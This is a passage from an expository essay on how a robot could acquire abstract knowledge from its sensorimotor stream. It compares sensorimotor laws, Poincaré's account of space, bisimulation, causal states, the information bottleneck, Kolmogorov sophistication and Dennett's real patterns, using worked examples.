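A *sensorimotor law* is a rule for how sensation changes when the agent moves in a certain way. In the table, the law for glass is that the skin moves up and down by 0.5 units for each centimetre of stroking. The psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë made such laws the basis of a theory of perception in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). O'Regan has often used softness as an example. On this theory, to feel that a sponge is soft is to know that it will give way when you press it. Resting a motionless finger on the sponge produces no sensation that amounts to softness.

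The theory combines two claims, one of which is about what an agent knows when it perceives something. Laflaquière (2018) summarises this claim in *A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features*, writing that perception comes from knowing how one's actions would transform the sensory inputs, and not directly from processing those inputs. On this view, a robot that correctly predicts how far its finger will sink into various objects under various forces knows which of them are soft, in the sense that matters for Ring's description.

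O'Regan and Noë make the stronger claim that the conscious feel of softness consists in the perceiver using its grasp of such laws. They consider it a mistake to look for a further inner sensation that the brain produces and science must explain.

One objection is that a machine could master the laws without feeling anything. O'Regan and Noë discuss a missile guidance system that has, in a sense, mastered how the image of an aircraft changes as the missile turns, though few people would say the missile sees the aircraft as a person does. They reply that awareness also requires the perceiver to use what it is doing in thought and planning, which the missile cannot do.

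This deals with the missile, but the same objection applies to a robot that also plans and reasons. A critic can still ask why that robot should feel anything, and O'Regan and Noë can only answer that nothing remains to be explained once everything it can do has been described. Whether that answer is acceptable depends on what one already thinks about consciousness. An account of high-level knowledge needs only the claim about what the agent knows, which would still hold if the claim about experience were false.

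### A simulated eye that finds uniform patches and edges

Vision has a counterpart to smoothness. An eye looking at an evenly grey wall receives the same input however it moves. If it looks at a straight edge, the input changes unless the eye moves along the edge. Touching corduroy is similar to looking at an edge, since the fabric feels fairly smooth along the ridges and rough across them.

Laflaquière tested whether an agent could find these patterns without knowing how its sensors worked. His simulated eye had 25 light-sensitive cells placed at random in a disk, and two motors that shifted it horizontally and vertically. Each cell had its own randomly chosen rule for turning brightness into a reading. An even grey patch therefore produced 25 different readings, so the agent could not recognize it by looking for equal ones.

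The arbitrary rules do not affect what stays constant. Suppose a patch gets brighter from left to right and does not vary vertically. One cell's reading might rise by 3 when the eye moves a step to the right, while another's falls by 500. When the eye moves up, neither reading changes.

In the first experiment, the agent made 1,000 random movements over each of 2,000 patches. Singular value decomposition then identified which directions of movement changed the readings and how strongly. When no direction changed the readings much, the patch was nearly uniform. The direction with no effect gave the orientation of the edge. The agent found this direction correctly, and Laflaquière could arrange the patches by how uniform they were and by the orientation of their edges.

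The agent began with no information about its sensors, but Laflaquière designed the conditions carefully. The simulation returned the eye to the centre of the patch after each movement, which he acknowledges can seem artificial. All the patches in the first experiment were straight gradients, so each had a direction in which nothing changed. The experiment shows that an agent can use its raw data to find movements that leave sensation unchanged, but Laflaquière chose in advance to look for this kind of law.

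### Space as the changes that movement can cancel

The mathematician Henri Poincaré gave a similar explanation of how we acquire the idea of space in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). If a cup slides to the left, its image on the retina changes, but turning your eyes to the left can roughly restore the original image. No movement of yours can undo a change in the cup's colour. Poincaré argued that we recognise a *change of position* because we can cancel it by moving ourselves. He concluded that a being that could not move would never acquire the idea of space.

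A simple example is an agent with three light sensors in a row above a strip with the brightness values 5, 2, 9, 4, 7. The sensors are over the middle three values, so they read (2, 9, 4). If the strip slides one place to the left, the readings become (9, 4, 7), and the agent can restore (2, 9, 4) by also moving one place to the left. If a lamp instead doubled the brightness of the whole strip, the readings would become (4, 18, 8), and no movement would restore the original ones.

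With a different strip, 3, 3, 8, 1, 6, the same slide changes the readings from (3, 8, 1) to (8, 1, 6). These numbers have little in common with those from the first strip, but the same command cancels both changes. The agent can therefore treat both changes as a shift of one place, whatever numbers are on the strip. If the strip slides two places, two commands to the left cancel the change, so the agent can measure distances by counting commands.

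The agent needs suitable surroundings to learn this. On a uniform strip, no shift would change the readings, so there would be nothing to cancel. On a strip that alternates between two values, moving left or right would cancel a shift equally well, so the agent could not tell which way the strip had moved.

Alexander Terekhov and O'Regan developed Poincaré's idea with simulated agents in *Space as an invention of biological organisms* (2013) and *Learning abstract perceptual notions* (2019). Their agent moved in a one-dimensional world and had no built-in notion of space. It learned how shifts transform its sensory input, regardless of what was shifting, and could then represent its own movements in proportion to the actual distances. Terekhov and O'Regan designed the learning procedure for this purpose, so the result shows more about what the data contain than about how an animal or a general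 learning program would find it.

In a 2019 paper, Laflaquière and Michael Garcia Ortiz used a less specialised task, training simulated agents to predict their next sensations from their present ones and their motor commands. Under some kinds of exploration, the agents' internal code for motor commands came to reflect which sensor positions were neighbours and how far apart the positions were. The training did not explicitly require a map of these positions, but the researchers had chosen the form of the network and the kinds of exploration.

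Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018), in *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures*, applied a related idea to objects. Their agent viewed a 20-by-20 grid of squares through a 3-by-3 window. Two patches on the grid kept their patterns as they moved, while the background sometimes changed at random. Each square had one of three values, drawn in the same way for the patches and the background, so the agent could not tell from a single view whether it was looking at an object.

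Over 30 million steps, the agent jumped around at random and recorded which views followed which movements. Moving from one part of a patch to another usually led to the same view, wherever the patch was. A program that searched for groups of views strongly linked in this way found three, one for each patch and one for the background, as Le Hir and colleagues had expected. They had chosen how many types of view to distinguish, how reliable a link had to be, and the rule for deciding the number of groups.

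### Abstraction without many layers

In Ring's scheme, the smoothness forecast would belong to layer 1, because it uses only raw readings and motor commands. Correcting it for speed takes one division, and Metzger and Toscani's exponent may need little more than a ratio of two signals. Ring's robot does not represent a doorway until layer 11. If the number of layers measured how far knowledge is from the raw signals, smoothness would be very close to them.

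Yet the corrected value is the same for fast and slow strokes on the same piece of glass, even though the raw readings are very different. This suggests that a feature only one calculation away from the sensors can still be abstract, because it stays the same when the agent changes how it explores a thing. Some of Ring's deeper features are also stable in this way. Without early stopping, his forecast of whether something is adjacent would stay the same whichever way the robot turned.

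A smoothness feature must change when the surface does, at least if the difference is large enough to matter. Staying the same whatever the agent does is not enough, because a feature that always equals 0 also does that. The feature need not be exactly constant for a given surface, since even people find textures slightly smoother at 40 mm/s, and most would still say they know how smooth glass is.

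The agent's own movement is less important for smoothness than for space. Boundy-Singer and colleagues moved the textures while the finger stayed still, and people's ratings still hardly changed with speed. To judge smoothness, the agent needs skin and surface to move against each other, and it needs some way to allow for their speed, using either its motor commands or signals from its skin. An agent that could never move might therefore still learn which surfaces are smooth if someone stroked its fingertip with enough of them, although it could not learn where those surfaces are if Poincaré is right.

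## Defining abstraction by depth or by discarded detail

A robot can compute endlessly many features from its sensorimotor stream, and most of them are worthless. A definition of abstraction has to pick out the few that deserve the name. Four cases help to compare the candidates:

- the layout of a room
- the smoothness of a surface, measured as vibration per centimetre of stroking
- the parity of the last thousand pixels, which is 1 if an odd number of them are bright and 0 otherwise
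- the exact arrangement of dots on a television that shows only static, where each dot is bright or dark at random

A good definition should admit the layout and the smoothness and exclude the other two.

Parity takes some effort to compute, since it depends on all thousand pixels, but it is practically useless for prediction. Suppose the camera has a thousand pixels, so that each image replaces the one before, and each pixel has a 1 per cent chance of flickering to the wrong value. Even a robot that knew exactly what it was looking at could guess the parity with a probability of success less than a billionth above one half. For the same reason, the robot can learn practically nothing from the parity about what it is looking at or what it will see next.

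Only the particular arrangement of dots in the static is worthless. Knowing that the camera is facing static is still useful, because the robot can then expect more of it. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prefer to call such an arrangement of dots a configuration and reserve "pattern" for something that helps with prediction.

### Counting layers

Ring came closest to a definition in saying that an abstraction is a function of the stream, and that deeper layering generally produces greater abstraction. All four test cases are functions of the stream, so depth would have to distinguish them. A feature's depth could be the number of operations in the longest chain from the raw signals to that feature.

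By this measure, smoothness is shallow because computing it takes little more than a sum and a division. Parity can be very deep, since a robot that computes it one pixel at a time, changing its answer at each bright pixel, needs 999 operations after the first pixel. The arrangement of the static has a depth of 0, but if the robot scrambled it through a hundred reversible steps, the result would be deep and still useless.

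Parity doesn't even have a fixed depth. If the robot combines the pixels in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, it needs only 10 rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Two layers are enough if one operation can compare a count with a threshold. In the first layer, unit 1 is on if at least one pixel is bright, unit 2 is on if at least two are, and so on up to 1,000. The second layer adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. With seven bright pixels, the result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number is odd. The same feature therefore has a depth of 999, 10 or 2, depending on what counts as one step.

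Ring's own layers have this problem too. In a footnote, he says "layers" means only that more abstract features may depend on less abstract ones. He puts the whole touch map in layer 3, although each position is a prediction about its neighbour. If every such dependence counted as a layer, position 6, directly behind the robot, would be in layer 7. The forecast of whether anything is adjacent would be in layer 2, because its definition refers only to the touch forecast. Ring puts it in layer 4, above the touch map. His order is more sensible, but it comes from his judgement of what each feature contributes rather than from a count of dependencies.

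These counterexamples don't refute Ring, because he writes "generally" and never claims that every deep feature is abstract. Besides depth, he asks that each layer provide a richer, more descriptive and easier-to-use vocabulary for the next, and that the method that builds the layers discover regularities. He compares the top layer to the outputs of a deep neural network, but a network with random weights is just as deep as a trained one. The two differ because training selects features that help with some task.

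A feature is therefore abstract mostly because it is useful, and depth is at best a common side effect. But being useful for the next layer is not enough, because a parity feature is useful for building further parity features. At some point, the features have to help the robot predict or control something. This suggests asking which differences between situations the robot could forget without predicting the future any worse.

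### Grouping states with the same future

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of forgetting *state abstraction*. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines a state abstraction as any function that assigns each environment state to an abstract state, which is in effect a group of states. This definition is as permissive as Ring's "function of the stream", so the rule for grouping states is the important part.

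The strictest common rule is *bisimulation*. Two states may share a group only if, for every action, they have

1. the same probabilities for the next values of the signals that matter, and
2. the same probability of leading to each group.

In most of this research, the only signal that matters is the *reward*, a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. The rule works equally well for a touch reading.

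Suppose a robot is either at a wall or one step away from it, and the wallpaper is striped, dotted or plain. That makes six states. The robot can reach out, roll forward or roll backward, and a barrier stops it from backing more than one step away. If the robot only has to predict touch, the following table describes everything that can happen.

| Where the robot is | Reach out | Roll forward | Roll backward |
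|---|---|---|---|
| At the wall | Touch 1, stays | Touch 0, stays | Touch 0, moves one step away |
| One step away | Touch 0, stays | Touch 0, moves to the wall | Touch 0, stays |

The wallpaper makes no difference to any entry, so the six states fall into two groups. If the robot also has to predict its camera images, all six states stay separate. If the camera could only distinguish plain from patterned wallpaper, there would be four groups.

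The condition about where actions lead also separates positions that give the same touch reading. If the robot could be two steps from the wall, reaching out would give a 0 there, just as it does one step away. But rolling forward reaches the wall only from one step away, so the two positions can't share a group. In a large room, the robot would need a separate group for every distance at which its future touches differ. Bisimulation discards the wallpaper but keeps the exact position, so no single group corresponds to "in a room", though the robot could still work out from its group whether it is in one.

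This suggests a test for features. A feature passes if it has the same value throughout each group, and so doesn't depend on the details the grouping discards. The layout passes if touch is one of the chosen signals, and smoothness passes if vibration is. Parity fails because it can change between 0 and 1 while the future the robot can expect stays the same. The arrangement of the static fails because the robot can expect the same future whichever random dots are on the screen.

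These verdicts depend on the choice of signals. If someone rewarded the robot for pressing a button whenever the parity was odd, the grouping would have to keep the parity. That is arguably the right result, since parity would then predict something. But the choice of signals can also remove things that clearly are abstract. In Abel's example, an agent whose only goal is to reach the exit at the far end of a wide hallway can ignore its side-to-side position, which reduces a grid of N × M positions to M groups. This abstraction works well for getting out, but it discards the agent's distances from the side walls, and Ring's account of knowing that one is in a hallway depended on those distances.

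A looser rule can discard even more. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman arranged five such rules in order, so that any grouping allowed by one is also allowed by the next. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each one preserves:

1. the one-step model, as in bisimulation
2. the value of every action under every policy
3. the value of every action, assuming the best behaviour afterwards
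4. the best action and its value
5. the best action only

An agent loses no reward by planning with any of the first four rules, but the fifth can give it a worse policy. Walsh and colleagues show this in a small grid world where a state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the present colour, and another changes the counter, with a fixed penalty. Rule 3 keeps the coordinates and the colour, because the colour affects the value of an action. Rule 4 keeps only the coordinates, so whether the colour is a relevant detail depends on the rule. Rule 5 keeps just one coordinate, and an agent that plans with this rule in a new version of the world gets a worse policy.

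Exact grouping is also fragile. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that it achieves nothing in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. If the finger slipped off the dotted wallpaper once in a thousand reaches, the robot would need separate groups for dotted walls, even if only touch mattered.

States could instead be grouped when their values differ by no more than a set tolerance, but this may not produce a natural set of groups. Suppose three states have values of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.96, and the tolerance is 0.1. The middle state can share a group with either of the others, but the outer two can't share one. Fixed bins avoid this problem by grouping, for example, all values above 0.8 and up to 0.9, but they separate 0.79 from 0.81 while grouping 0.81 with 0.89. Either method requires someone to choose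 how much difference to ignore.

The choice can lose an agent much of its reward. For the tolerance method, Abel gives an upper limit of 2εR/(1 − γ)² on the reward an agent might lose, where ε is the tolerance, R the largest reward and γ the discount factor. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, no agent can expect a total reward of more than 10. A tolerance of 0.01 limits the loss to 2, but a tolerance of 0.1 gives a limit of 20, which exceeds that total and so guarantees nothing.

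### Grouping pasts with the same future

Bisimulation groups the states of the environment, but Ring's robot has only its past readings and commands. Shalizi and Crutchfield group the pasts instead. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probability for every possible future:

P(future | past A) = P(future | past B)

A robot's future also depends on what it does, so two pasts are equivalent only if they lead to the same probabilities for future observations under every series of commands it might give. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) develop this theory for processes with inputs in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*. Predictive state representations similarly treat two pasts as equivalent if every test has the same prediction after both.

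Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that an agent that remembers only its causal state can predict as well as one that remembers its entire past. All pasts in a causal state give the same probabilities for the future, so it doesn't matter which of them occurred. They also prove that no coarser grouping predicts as well. A group that contained pasts from two causal states would mix two different sets of probabilities, and the agent would be less certain about the future than it could have been. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes causal states as the coarsest grouping that captures all the available information about the observed signals.

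A standard example is the *even process*, in which 1s come only in runs of even length. A robot could observe it on a tiled floor where black tiles (1) always come in pairs and white tiles (0) come singly. After each white tile or completed pair, the next tile is equally likely to be white or black. The robot's readings might begin 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.

All that matters for predicting the next tile is whether the robot has seen an even or odd number of black tiles since the last white one:

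- After an even number, including none, the next tile is black with probability 0.5. A white tile leaves the number even, and a black one makes it odd.
- After an odd number, the next tile is certain to be black, which makes the number even again.

These are the two causal states. The robot moves from the even state to the odd state half of the time, and always returns on the next step. The odd state is therefore half as common as the even state, so its probability is 1/3 and the even state's is 2/3.

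*Entropy* measures how uncertain a quantity is, in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible values, where p is the probability of each value. For the causal states of the even process, it is

(2/3 × 0.585) + (1/3 × 1.585) = 0.918 bits

Shalizi and Crutchfield call this number the *statistical complexity* of the process, and it is the average amount of memory needed to predict as well as possible.

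Less than one bit of memory is enough, but no fixed number of recent readings can always supply it. If the last ten tiles were all black, the robot can't tell from those ten whether the run began with the first of them or one tile earlier. This happens in one out of 32 windows of ten tiles and one out of 1,024 windows of twenty, so a longer window makes the problem rarer but never removes it. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) likewise notes that no model based on a finite number of recent symbols can generate the process, but a model with two hidden states can.

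A related difficulty is that a robot that has just been switched on does not know which state the process is in. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) notes that no length of observation guarantees that an observer will know the state, because every symbol so far may have been a 1. Before the robot sees any tiles, the probability of the even state is 2/3. After one black tile it is 1/2, after two it is 2/3 again, and it keeps alternating until the first white tile reveals the state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls such temporary conditions *transient* states, in contrast to the *recurrent* states to which the process keeps returning. In *Agentic Information Theory* (2025), the even process has two transient and two recurrent states, and the long-run probability of the transient ones is 0.

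Parity can be a useful feature, since it is all that distinguishes the even state from the odd state. The robot can use the parity of a run of black tiles to determine whether the next tile can be white, but it learns nothing from the parity of a thousand flickering pixels. Because the same calculation can capture a regularity in one stream and be worthless in another, a definition based only on how a feature is computed can't classify both cases correctly.

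Shalizi and Crutchfield also define a grouping of pasts as capturing a pattern if, for some number L, knowing the group makes the next L readings less uncertain than L separate readings would be. In the even process, two thirds of all readings are 1s, so a single reading has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Given the causal state, the next reading has an entropy of 1 bit in the even state and 0 in the odd state, which averages to 0.667. The two causal states therefore capture a pattern, because knowing the state reduces uncertainty by about 0.25 bits per reading.

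No grouping can do this in static, because each dot is as uncertain after the robot has seen a million others as it was before. Barnett and Crutchfield give the equivalent example of repeated coin tosses, where all pasts belong to a single causal state and the statistical complexity is 0 bits. A robot that watched only static would likewise have nothing useful to remember, however complicated each screenful looked.

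The test for features carries over from bisimulation. A feature passes if it has the same value for all pasts in the same causal state. Parity and the arrangement of the static fail, while the layout and the smoothness pass, at least after the robot has explored enough for its past to determine them. The definition uses the whole stream, so nobody has to choose which signals matter.

Unfortunately, this also means that every predictable detail counts. Two robots in rooms with the same layout are in different causal states if the wallpaper differs, or even if one wall has a visible scratch. A feature that records the scratch passes as easily as one that records the layout. So does the probability that the robot will feel something if it reaches out now, a standard example of low-level knowledge. Causal states separate what is predictable from noise, which makes them a good definition of the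 regularities in a stream, but they don't identify which of these regularities are distant from the raw signals.

Causal states are also as exact as bisimulation: two pasts belong to different states if the futures they predict differ even slightly. Barnett and Crutchfield note that a process can have infinitely many causal states. Because a real robot's movements all differ slightly, it would probably be in a new state at almost every step.

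### Paying for memory

An agent with limited memory might be willing to predict slightly worse in return for remembering much less. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this exchange into a formula. Let X be the data, T a summary of the data, and Y whatever the summary is supposed to be informative about. The *mutual information* I(T;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing T reduces the uncertainty about Y, on average. The best summary is the one that minimises

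I(T;X) − β I(T;Y)

The first term penalizes the summary for how much information it retains about the data. The second rewards it for being useful, and β sets the weight of that reward relative to the penalty. If β is 0, the best summary puts everything into one group. As β grows, the summary keeps more detail.

For a robot, X could be its past and Y its future. The smallest summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting the future would then consist of the causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) discuss how causal states relate to the information bottleneck in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*. According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), the bottleneck was invented because most probability distributions have no exact minimal summary of this kind.

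To illustrate the exchange, suppose the six states of the robot near the papered wall are equally likely, and Y consists of the next camera image and the touch reading the robot would get if it reached out. The light is so dim that knowing the wallpaper reduces the uncertainty about the image by only 0.3 bits. Knowing the distance gives 1 bit about Y, because the distance determines the touch reading. The last three columns of the table give the value of the formula, and the lowest value in each column is the best.

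| Summary | Memory, I(T;X) | Prediction, I(T;Y) | β = 0.5 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups, by distance | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −9 |
| Six groups | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | −1.3 | −10.4 |

Among these three summaries, the robot should remember nothing if β is 0.5, only its distance if β is 3, and everything if β is 10. Causal states would have to include the wallpaper because it helps to predict the image, but at β = 3 the robot drops it because remembering it takes 1.6 bits of memory and adds only 0.3 bits of information about the image.

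Parity takes 1 bit to store and adds practically nothing to prediction, so the best summary leaves it out at any reasonable β. The arrangement of a thousand random dots would take 1,000 bits and add nothing at all. The layout and the smoothness are worth keeping, because what the agent learns from a tour of the room or a few strokes of the surface can inform its predictions for as long as the walls or the surface stay the same.

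The formula doesn't determine β, and Tishby and colleagues say that the trade-off has no single right solution. A designer could choose β directly or fix the amount of memory and look for the summary that predicts best within it, which they describe as equivalent. A memory limit seems less arbitrary, since every robot has one. But if a robot got more memory and began to remember the wallpaper too, its summary would be less abstract, even though it would know the layout just as well as before.

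The example also depends too much on the dim light. If someone turns on the lamp and the next image reveals the wallpaper completely, remembering the wallpaper takes 1.6 bits of memory and provides 1.6 bits of prediction. The six groups then give 2.6 − 2.6β, which is lower than the 1 − β of the two groups whenever β is more than 1. The robot should therefore remember the wallpaper at every β at which it should remember the distance. The bottleneck discards details that don't reliably predict the future, but a brightly lit scratch on the wall predicts it very reliably. A bit of memory can provide at most one bit of prediction, and the scratch reaches that limit as easily as the position of a door does.

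To keep the door and drop the scratch, someone has to choose a narrower Y, such as future touch readings only. Tishby and colleagues regard this choice as part of setting up the problem. In their example, which features of a speech recording are relevant depends on whether Y is the transcript or the speaker's identity. So the bottleneck measures how much detail a summary discards, but which details count as irrelevant depends on the person who picks Y.

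The following table gives the verdicts on the four test cases. For the bottleneck, a feature passes if the best summary determines its value.

| Definition | Room layout | Smoothness | Pixel parity | Arrangement of static | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Admits | Ranks near the bottom | Can rank at the top | Admits if scrambled | Which operations count as one step |
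| Bisimulation | Admits if touch matters | Admits if vibration matters | Excludes, unless a chosen signal depends on it | Excludes, unless a chosen signal depends on it | The signals to predict |
| Causal states | Admits, along with the wallpaper | Admits | Excludes | Excludes | Nothing beyond the stream itself |
| Information bottleneck | Admits if β is large enough and Y includes touch | Admits if β is large enough and Y includes vibration | Excludes, unless Y depends on it | Excludes, unless Y depends on it | β and Y |

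## Defining abstraction by compressible structure

One can also define a regularity as anything that allows a shorter description of the data. A robot can record a wall's position once and leave it out of its record of every later image, but it can't shorten its record of the random flicker in its pixels. Description length might therefore separate structure from noise without anyone having to choose which signals matter.

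### A floor plan and its exceptions

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A million dots that alternate between black and white have low complexity, because the program only has to repeat "black, white" half a million times. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself.

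Complexity alone doesn't measure abstraction, since static has more of it than any room. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* contrasts coin tosses, where every bit is noise, with observations of heavenly bodies, where a program can separate the laws of gravity from the details of the particular observations. In 1973, Kolmogorov suggested describing data in two such parts, a model and then whatever it takes to pick out the data given the model. In the version that statisticians use, the total length is

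L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x | H)

where L(H) is the length of the model H in bits and P(x | H) is the probability of the data under that model.

Suppose the robot from the parity example, with its thousand bright or dark pixels, tours a room for 10,000 frames. It could store every frame, or store a floor plan, the patterns on the walls, and rules for drawing the view from any position. With these, its known starting point and its own commands, it can predict each frame and record only the deviations. At the same 1 per cent flicker rate, the deviations take about 0.081 bits per pixel. The figures for the model are guesses.

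| What the robot stores | Bits |
|---|---|
| Raw frames | 10,000,000 |
| Model: drawing rules | 20,000 |
| Model: floor plan | 150 |
| Model: wall patterns | 850 |
| Deviations from the model | 808,000 |
| Model and deviations together | 829,000 |

*Sophistication* is the length of the shortest model that captures all the structure in the data. In one version of the definition, a model is a set S of possible data that includes x. It captures all the structure if x is a typical member of S, so that even the best description of x given S is hardly shorter than its number in a list of the members:

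K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c

Here |S| is the number of members in S and c is a small tolerance. For the robot, S could contain every stream that differs from the drawn views in about 1 per cent of pixels. If no shorter model works, the sophistication of the stream is about 21,000 bits. For static, S could contain every possible screen of dots, a set that takes very few bits to specify. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes the original definition, which likewise gives a random string high complexity and low sophistication.

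A feature of the stream passes this test if it belongs to the model rather than the deviations. The room layout passes because its 150 bits help to draw all 10,000 frames. Smoothness also passes. If knowing the surface saves 2 bits on each vibration reading, five readings save the 10 bits needed to store a number for that surface. The parity of a frame takes 1 bit to store and saves at most 1 bit of deviations, so there is no reason to put it in the model. The arrangement of the static belongs entirely to the deviations.

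The scratch on the wall, which was a problem for the definitions based on grouping states, is also a problem for this one. Suppose the scratch takes 40 bits to describe and changes three pixels in each frame where it is visible. Including it in the model saves about 6.5 bits for each of those pixels, or about 20 bits per frame. If the scratch is visible in only one frame, that is less than the 40 bits needed to describe it, so the shortest description would treat it as noise. If it is visible in 500 frames, including it saves nearly 10,000 bits, so the shortest description would make it part of the model, just like the walls.

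### Two obstacles, and a worse one

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding the shortest program for some data requires knowing which shorter programs eventually output it, and there is no general way to tell a program that will never stop from one that needs more time. Any program that reproduces the data gives an upper limit on its complexity, so a robot can show that its stream has structure by finding a short description, but it usually can't show that no shorter one exists. A theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that any formal proof system has some limit L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) states that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. The same theorem rules out proving that any particular string has high sophistication.

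The reference language also matters. The complexities of the same data in two programming languages differ by at most a constant, which depends on the languages and not on the data. A language with built-in drawing rules would save only 20,000 of the 829,000 bits needed for the robot's full tour. But the model starts to shorten the description after two frames in that language, and only after 23 in a language without the rules. The language would therefore determine whether a robot that has seen ten frames has found a regularity.

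The division into two parts is even less reliable than the total length. Suppose the whole model is the instruction "Treat the second part as a program, and run it for at most a trillion trillion steps," which takes perhaps a few hundred bits. The drawing rules, the floor plan and the deviations can then all go into the second part, and the total length hardly changes. But the sophistication falls from 21,000 bits to a few hundred, and the floor plan is no longer part of the model.

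*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) proves that allowing longer models does little to shorten a string's two-part description unless the string contains information about which programs eventually stop. Epstein concludes that two-part descriptions need limits on which models are allowed. For example, a designer could require each model to consist of a floor plan, wall patterns and drawing rules. The model would then contain the layout, but partly because the designer had required it to.

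### Dennett's bar codes

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) used compression to argue about what exists. He wanted to know whether beliefs are real, and began with the simpler question of when a pattern of dots is real. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of 90 dots. Every row alternated between ten black dots and ten white ones, a pattern he called *bar code*. He then added a different amount of noise to most of the frames.

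A *bit map* lists every dot and takes 900 bits. Dennett suggested describing a frame as bar code followed by a list of exceptions. The table compares this method with the most efficient code for random exceptions, assuming that describing bar code takes 50 bits and giving the position of a dot takes 10 bits.

| Frame | Noise | Bits, listing each exception | Bits, most efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|
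| D | 1% | 140 | 120 |
| B | 10% | 950 | 470 |
| A and C | 25% | 2,300 | 780 |
| E | 33% | 3,020 | 870 |
| F | 50% | 4,550 | 950 |

A list of the exceptions is shorter than the bit map only for frame D, but a better code is also shorter for A, B, C and E. No code based on the bar code pattern is shorter for F, where the noise has destroyed the pattern. The same effect appears in six checkerboard images by Tyler Millhouse, which Geometry Matters reproduces. Each image is 65 KB uncompressed. As the noise increases, the compressed size rises from 1 KB through 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB to the full 65 KB.

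Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He considers a way to cheat by naming each frame with a letter and transmitting only the letter. But a general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and most of those names would be 900 bits long.

Dennett distinguishes three attitudes to noise. Someone might want to preserve every exception, or only the fact that the frame is bar code with 25 per cent noise, or only the fact that it is bar code. Frames A and C differ dot by dot, but they have the same pattern if only the amount of noise matters. This is close to what Ring needs "removed from the raw signals" to mean, since each description leaves out more of the dots than the one before. But for Dennett, how much to leave out depends on people's interests.

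Dennett also accepts that two observers can rightly use different patterns. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the bar code pattern and is wrong 33 per cent of the time. Brown has found a complicated pattern in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but his calculations are slow. If Jones makes 100 one-pound bets at even odds in the time Brown makes 20, Jones wins 34 pounds and Brown wins 18. Both make money, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them has found the real pattern.

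Dennett argues that observers choose which pattern to use but not whether it works, so abstraction isn't just a matter of taste. A robot could call anything noise and claim to have found whatever remained, but that wouldn't make the pattern work. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in events, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on them.

The reply is convincing about astrology. It helps less in choosing among the many patterns that do allow a shorter description than the bit map. "The top row of frame D is striped" is one such pattern, and so is the same statement about any other row. Dennett's criterion can show that a robot has found a pattern in its data, but it gives no reason to call the layout of a room more abstract than a stripe in one corner of one image.

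### An encrypted lamp

A fifth test case makes the words "whether or not anyone can concoct it" harder to accept. A lamp in the robot's room flashes a million bits, which a computer produces by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret 128-bit key. Finzi and colleagues describe a widely used pseudorandom number generator that works this way.

The flashes are completely regular. If the encryption program takes 5,000 bits, the program and the key together describe all million flashes in about 5,100 bits. But without the key, the robot can't tell the flashes from coin tosses. Trying every key at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, and cryptographers believe a good cipher allows no practical shortcut.

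The lamp's pattern is real by Dennett's criterion. In a footnote, he accepts something similar about the random-number generator in an ordinary computer, whose output has a short description and is therefore not truly random. But he also holds that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, and uses this to deny that frame F contains one. In an ordinary sense, the lamp's pattern is no more recognisable than the one in F. The difference is that someone who learned the key could recognise the lamp's pattern.

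Ring requires the agent to detect the regularity, and a robot without the key can't, however long it watches. A definition of high-level knowledge should therefore exclude this regularity for that robot and allow it for one that has the key. Definitions that ignore computing limits can't distinguish between the two robots. Causal states fail too, because a long enough record of past flashes determines the key, and with it every future flash, even though no robot could work out the key from that record.

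### Structure that a limited observer can find

Limited computing power can also make abstract concepts useful. In the Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off according to one simple rule, and some groups of five cells, called gliders, move across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power could calculate everything that follows from the starting grid and the rule, without needing the concept of a glider. An observer who can't calculate a million steps does better to predict that the glider will keep moving unless something gets in its way. Dennett uses this example, as do Finzi and colleagues.

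Finzi and colleagues define a measure for observers with limited time. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

This is the two-part description again, where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over the possible values of the data X. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, short for "epistemic complexity". The remaining term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to such an observer.

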